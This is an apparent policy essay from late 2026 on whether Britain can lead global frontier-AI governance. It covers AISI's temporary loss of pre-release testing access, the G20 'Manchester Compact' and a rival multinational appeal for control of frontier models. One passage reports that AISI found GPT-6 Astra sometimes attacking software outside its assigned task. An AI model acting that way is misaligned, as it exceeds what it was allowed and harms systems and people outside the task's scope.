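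The rules that developers must obey came from elsewhere, mainly the European Union and a few American states. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross wrote that Britain had a clear ambition to bring forward AI legislation, but AISI still has no power to compel developers. A British law on frontier models could have given other parliaments something firmer to copy than an institute, although developers might have kept their best models out of Britain in response.

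## Can a country lead if the most advanced models are built elsewhere?

Britain wants governments to agree on rules for models built mostly by American and Chinese companies. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company. A middle power, meaning a country other than the United States or China that has diplomatic and technical weight, cannot give orders to developers abroad or veto what the two strongest governments do. It leads only if it gets others to do something they would not otherwise have done.

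### Six kinds of influence

Britain's main asset is trusted expertise. Most governments cannot test a frontier model, so they rely on others to tell them what it can do. They may trust a British institute more than the company selling the model or a superpower competing to lead in AI. Singapore is attempting something similar. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that a Singaporean minister welcomed OpenAI's mention of the country's institute in an article on safety standards, and said that international cooperation must be backed by practical work. But nobody has to act on expert advice, and it goes out of date within months if the experts stop seeing new models.

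Convening a summit takes few resources, and even rivals can accept an invitation. The host chooses the guests and usually writes the first draft of any joint statement. Before the Bletchley summit, O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, urged Britain to take a problem-solving role in AI governance. However, guests can leave without making commitments, and a later host can change the agenda, as France did.

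A country can also lead by passing a law and showing others that it works. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that Britain, unlike the EU, has avoided regulating the development of frontier AI. The governing Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies building the most powerful models. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted common international principles first and had set no timetable for a British law. Other governments can fairly reply that he is asking them to accept rules that Britain hasn't adopted.

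In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Britain's early laws to protect child workers achieved little because nobody could enforce them, so in 1833 the government appointed factory inspectors, though only four for thousands of mills. With AI, Britain has the opposite problem, because it has inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

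A country could also attach conditions to market access. Britain is the world's third-largest market for AI, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

Access to a country's market gives its government only limited leverage over a foreign developer. Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit, $800 million of it in Britain, and a British safety condition would cost it $2 billion a year worldwide. The company would do better to leave Britain, though a cheaper condition, such as a $50 million audit, would be worth accepting. A ban on sales also wouldn't affect a model that its developer uses only in its own offices in California. Ministers could get round this by making sales in Britain depend on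 the company's conduct as well as the product. For example, they could require it to let independent experts examine how it uses its unreleased models.

Control of a key supply would give a country much more influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in principle slow AI development everywhere. But those machines contain American parts, so the US government has a say over who gets them. Suppliers also tend to see their position as a source of income. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs treats minerals, energy and chip-making as the basis of shared prosperity and economic security. Britain has no equivalent of ASML. Its scarcest supply is probably people, including DeepMind's researchers in London, and they can move abroad.

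Finally, several middle powers can form a coalition. If the countries that provide $6 billion of the developer's profit all set the same condition, and it costs $2 billion to meet, the company would earn more by complying. Members can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published in 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, proposed that Britain and the EU form a bloc for managing AI risk. This makes even more sense now, because Britain has evaluators but lacks the EU's legal powers, and the EU has few evaluators. But every member has its own trade and military ties with the US, which could threaten the most exposed members one at a time.

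### How AISI lost access and got it back

In September 2026 Britain learned how easily another government could interrupt its access to models for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

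Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint, an Indian newspaper retelling the story, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with allies, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard.

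It is unclear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model. Mint says only that Anthropic appears to have complied, and Bloomberg had reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. British officials quoted by the Financial Times suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

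De Zoete played down the damage. He wrote that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable systems, had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and could examine models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". This is partly reasonable, because if two companies' models are about equally good at hacking, testing one gives a rough idea of what the other can do. But behaviour and safeguards vary from model to model, so AISI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software outside its task is weak evidence of whether Mythos 5.1 would do the same. De Zoete also wrote before Politico's report. If the White House had kept OpenAI's new models from AISI as well, AISI could no longer have tested one company's models in place of another's.

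On 12 October Narayan announced that Washington had reversed its policy. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

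The arrangement seems to have held, at least at OpenAI. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which would have required the company's cooperation.

A pessimist would conclude from this episode that Britain's expertise depends on American permission. AISI had done nothing wrong, yet a request from one office in Washington put its work in doubt, and no law or treaty gave it a right to notice, reasons or an appeal. An optimist would conclude that AISI was valuable enough to win the permission back. It is much larger than the American testing centre, so the United States gets a lot of extra testing of its own companies' models at British expense. Washington gave way within weeks, even though President Trump was openly hostile to Burnham's plans for global rules.

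The pessimistic reading has better evidence, because the permission was plainly removable, while nobody outside the White House knows why it was restored. Bloomberg described AISI's restored access as preferential, which fits the idea that its expertise mattered. But Britain is also an unusually close military ally, and royal hospitality may have helped. If Washington later gives the same access to allies with much weaker institutes, expertise probably wasn't the reason.

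The announcement came about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. AISI had found that models anyone can download were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. A government that went six weeks without access to a new model would therefore lose roughly a fifth to a third of the time it has to prepare before downloadable models catch up.

A written agreement would offer some protection by requiring the American government to give notice and reasons before it blocked a test. A chance to negotiate one arose in June, when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). An American president could still break such an agreement, but doing so would strain relations with several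 allies at once.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he cited the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. He said the G20 had formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then put into practice.

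The method may be sound, but conditions were easier in 2008. The banks had already failed, and almost every member was losing money and wanted help. With AI, the disaster that matters most hasn't happened, and some members expect to gain from the race.

On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree. 10 Downing Street set out its four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
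2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A government could turn the second and third principles into rules fairly easily, as Australia plans to do for incident reports. The first is harder because it describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The principles also don't specify who counts as independent or what should happen if a model fails a check.

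The prime minister and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them, according to Enikos, a Greek news site that retold Politico's December analysis of the plan. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the principles needed much more work. An unnamed Labour MP complained that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

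Some officials have a more careful, two-stage plan. Governments would start with technical standards, which the AI companies could largely supervise themselves. They would then seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist. Company-run standards would be much easier to agree on, but each company would interpret them for itself, as companies do with the promises they made in Seoul. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on society's resilience until August, expected fully developed standards to take years.

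The timetable is slow:

- December 2026: Burnham takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami. Nobody expects a separate session on AI.
- December or January, then March: the leaders' representatives work out what the summit will try to agree.
- 27–28 November 2027: the leaders meet in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

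Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. AISI's directors had just warned him that AI research could speed up substantially during 2027, so even a successful summit might produce rules that were already out of date. The Straits Times reports that he accepted the world had to act before the summit, but he has not said which measures should come first.

He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A partnership with Canada, renewed on 13 October, shows what this could involve. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise to share information about new models, work towards compatible standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They can exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

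This kind of help is useful even if the Compact fails, because a government with its own testers is harder for a company to mislead. But AISI cannot provide it on a large scale. If it lent two people to each of 20 countries, it would lose about 40 per cent of its staff. It also cannot share access to an American model unless the developer agrees, and the US government might well object.

### Is Britain neutral enough to be a broker?

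A broker has to be acceptable to both sides. On the day Burnham made his UN speech, Britain announced a partnership with the US Department of War on military AI. His institute depends on the cooperation of American companies, which the American government has just shown it can interrupt. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a British proposal was really an American one.

Britain does have some goodwill with China, having persuaded it to attend the Bletchley summit and sign the declaration. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, a commentary for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2024) saw AI safety as one of the few subjects on which Britain and China could usefully work together.

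Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best country to lead on global AI regulation. His support is useful, but an American company may prefer British leadership partly because the alternative is the European Union, which regulates it more strictly.

### A stronger appeal without Britain

On 21 September, the day before Burnham's speech, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the EU. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing. The appeal has much in common with the Compact but goes further.

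| | Joint call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Developers report them quickly |
| New international body | Governments should explore one that sets standards and verifies compliance | Not among the four principles |
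| Support | 20 countries and the EU | Britain is seeking the whole G20 |

The proposed body would also bring governments together when an AI system crossed an agreed threshold of ability. That could help address existential risk, because governments would have to meet before an accident happened. But the call is not binding, and it does not create the body or set any thresholds. Negotiators have found such details difficult since Seoul.

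Only six of the G20's 21 members have a leader or minister among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and the EU. This could still be the start of what one person familiar with the British discussions described to Politico as almost a "coalition of the willing". Britain has not joined, perhaps because ministers wanted to avoid annoying Trump or to keep the subject for their own presidency. But a country that hopes to lead these governments will need to explain why it wants less than they have already asked for.

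The G20 works by consensus, so a text for all its members can be no stronger than the most reluctant member will accept. A text for only the willing countries could be much stronger but would leave out most of the leading developers. Burnham could pursue both, with a short statement for everybody and a binding annex for those prepared to sign it, though members might then neglect the annex because they were satisfied with the statement.

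### What Washington and Beijing want

The US government openly opposes Burnham's aim. Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". The Associated Press (2026) reports that he has made beating China in AI a top priority for American security and the economy. It also quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". American voters might prefer a leader they can remove to an international body they can't, but people in other countries face the same risk and can't vote in US elections.

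Trump objects to global rules but is willing to talk to China directly. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

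China's position is less clear. It signs broad declarations and presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. But China did not join the September call, and the officials who spoke to Politico thought it might resist a formal agreement. It may welcome an organisation that it hosts but still refuse to let foreigners inspect its developers.

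The dialogue between the American and Chinese governments could do more to reduce existential risk than anything Britain has organised, because they have authority over nearly all the leading developers. But it could also leave other countries out, for example if the two agreed to warn each other about rogue systems without addressing risks that fall mainly on other countries. Britain's most useful contribution might then be technical, such as proposing a common definition of an incident so that officials on both sides know what they have promised to report.

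### Who else claims to lead?

The EU, the United States and China each have a different claim.

| | Best claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law and a large market | Few leading models and a small team of evaluators |
| United States | Most of the leading developers, and the power to restrict their exports | A president who rejects shared rules |
| China | The main alternative to American models, including many that anyone can download | Little prospect that Washington would accept its leadership |
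| Britain | The best-funded testing institute and the next G20 presidency | No law on frontier development, and reliance on American permission |

The United States would reduce the risk most if it chose to lead, because a single American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It currently leads in building AI, but the EU has a better claim to lead on rules, because developers may find it easier to meet EU standards everywhere than to run a separate version for Europe.

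Britain is weaker than all three on most measures, but other governments may find it less threatening. That is a modest advantage, and Britain could lose it by appearing to speak for Washington.

### Leading without a veto

Whether Britain's kind of leadership can reduce existential risk depends on how much a measure achieves when some countries stay out. Incident reports are useful even if only five countries share them, because each learns about failures that could happen to it too. By contrast, an international ban on superintelligence that the United States or China ignored would mostly restrain the countries least able to build it. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of such a ban called Britain "uniquely well placed" to lead the negotiations. Britain could certainly host them, but the ban's effect would still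 depend on whether the United States and China complied.

Safety standards fall somewhere in between. Suppose five developers each have a 0.2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, about 1 per cent in total. If Britain persuades four of them to adopt a standard that halves their risk, the total falls to 0.6 per cent. But if those four were already careful, with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, and the careless fifth developer, which refuses the standard, has a risk of 0.6 per cent, the total falls only to 0.8 per cent. If the standard also slows the careful developers so much that the careless one takes the lead and its risk rises to 0.8 per cent, the total returns to 1 per cent. So a country without a veto should start with measures that take developers little time, such as better monitoring of their agents.

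A country without the most advanced models can also prepare for stronger governments to change their minds. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it began pressing the United Nations in 1958 for an agreement to stop them spreading. The General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a text. Ireland could not have forced either of them to accept the proposal, but it kept the proposal under discussion until they wanted it.

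Preparing for an AI treaty would include developing ways to check that nobody is cheating. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Brakel (2026) welcomed the September call but asked governments to act more urgently. He wanted them to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, and to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. Such hardware might let inspectors confirm how a country was using its AI chips without seeing its secrets. Britain could pay for some of the research on this hardware without anybody's permission, and both superpowers might find it easier to trust equipment that neither had designed alone.

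The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took ten years, and AISI's directors fear that AI research could accelerate within a year. Burnham could shorten the wait by asking willing countries to start sharing incident reports in March, when the G20's negotiators are due to meet. He could leave the terms that need the United States and China until November.
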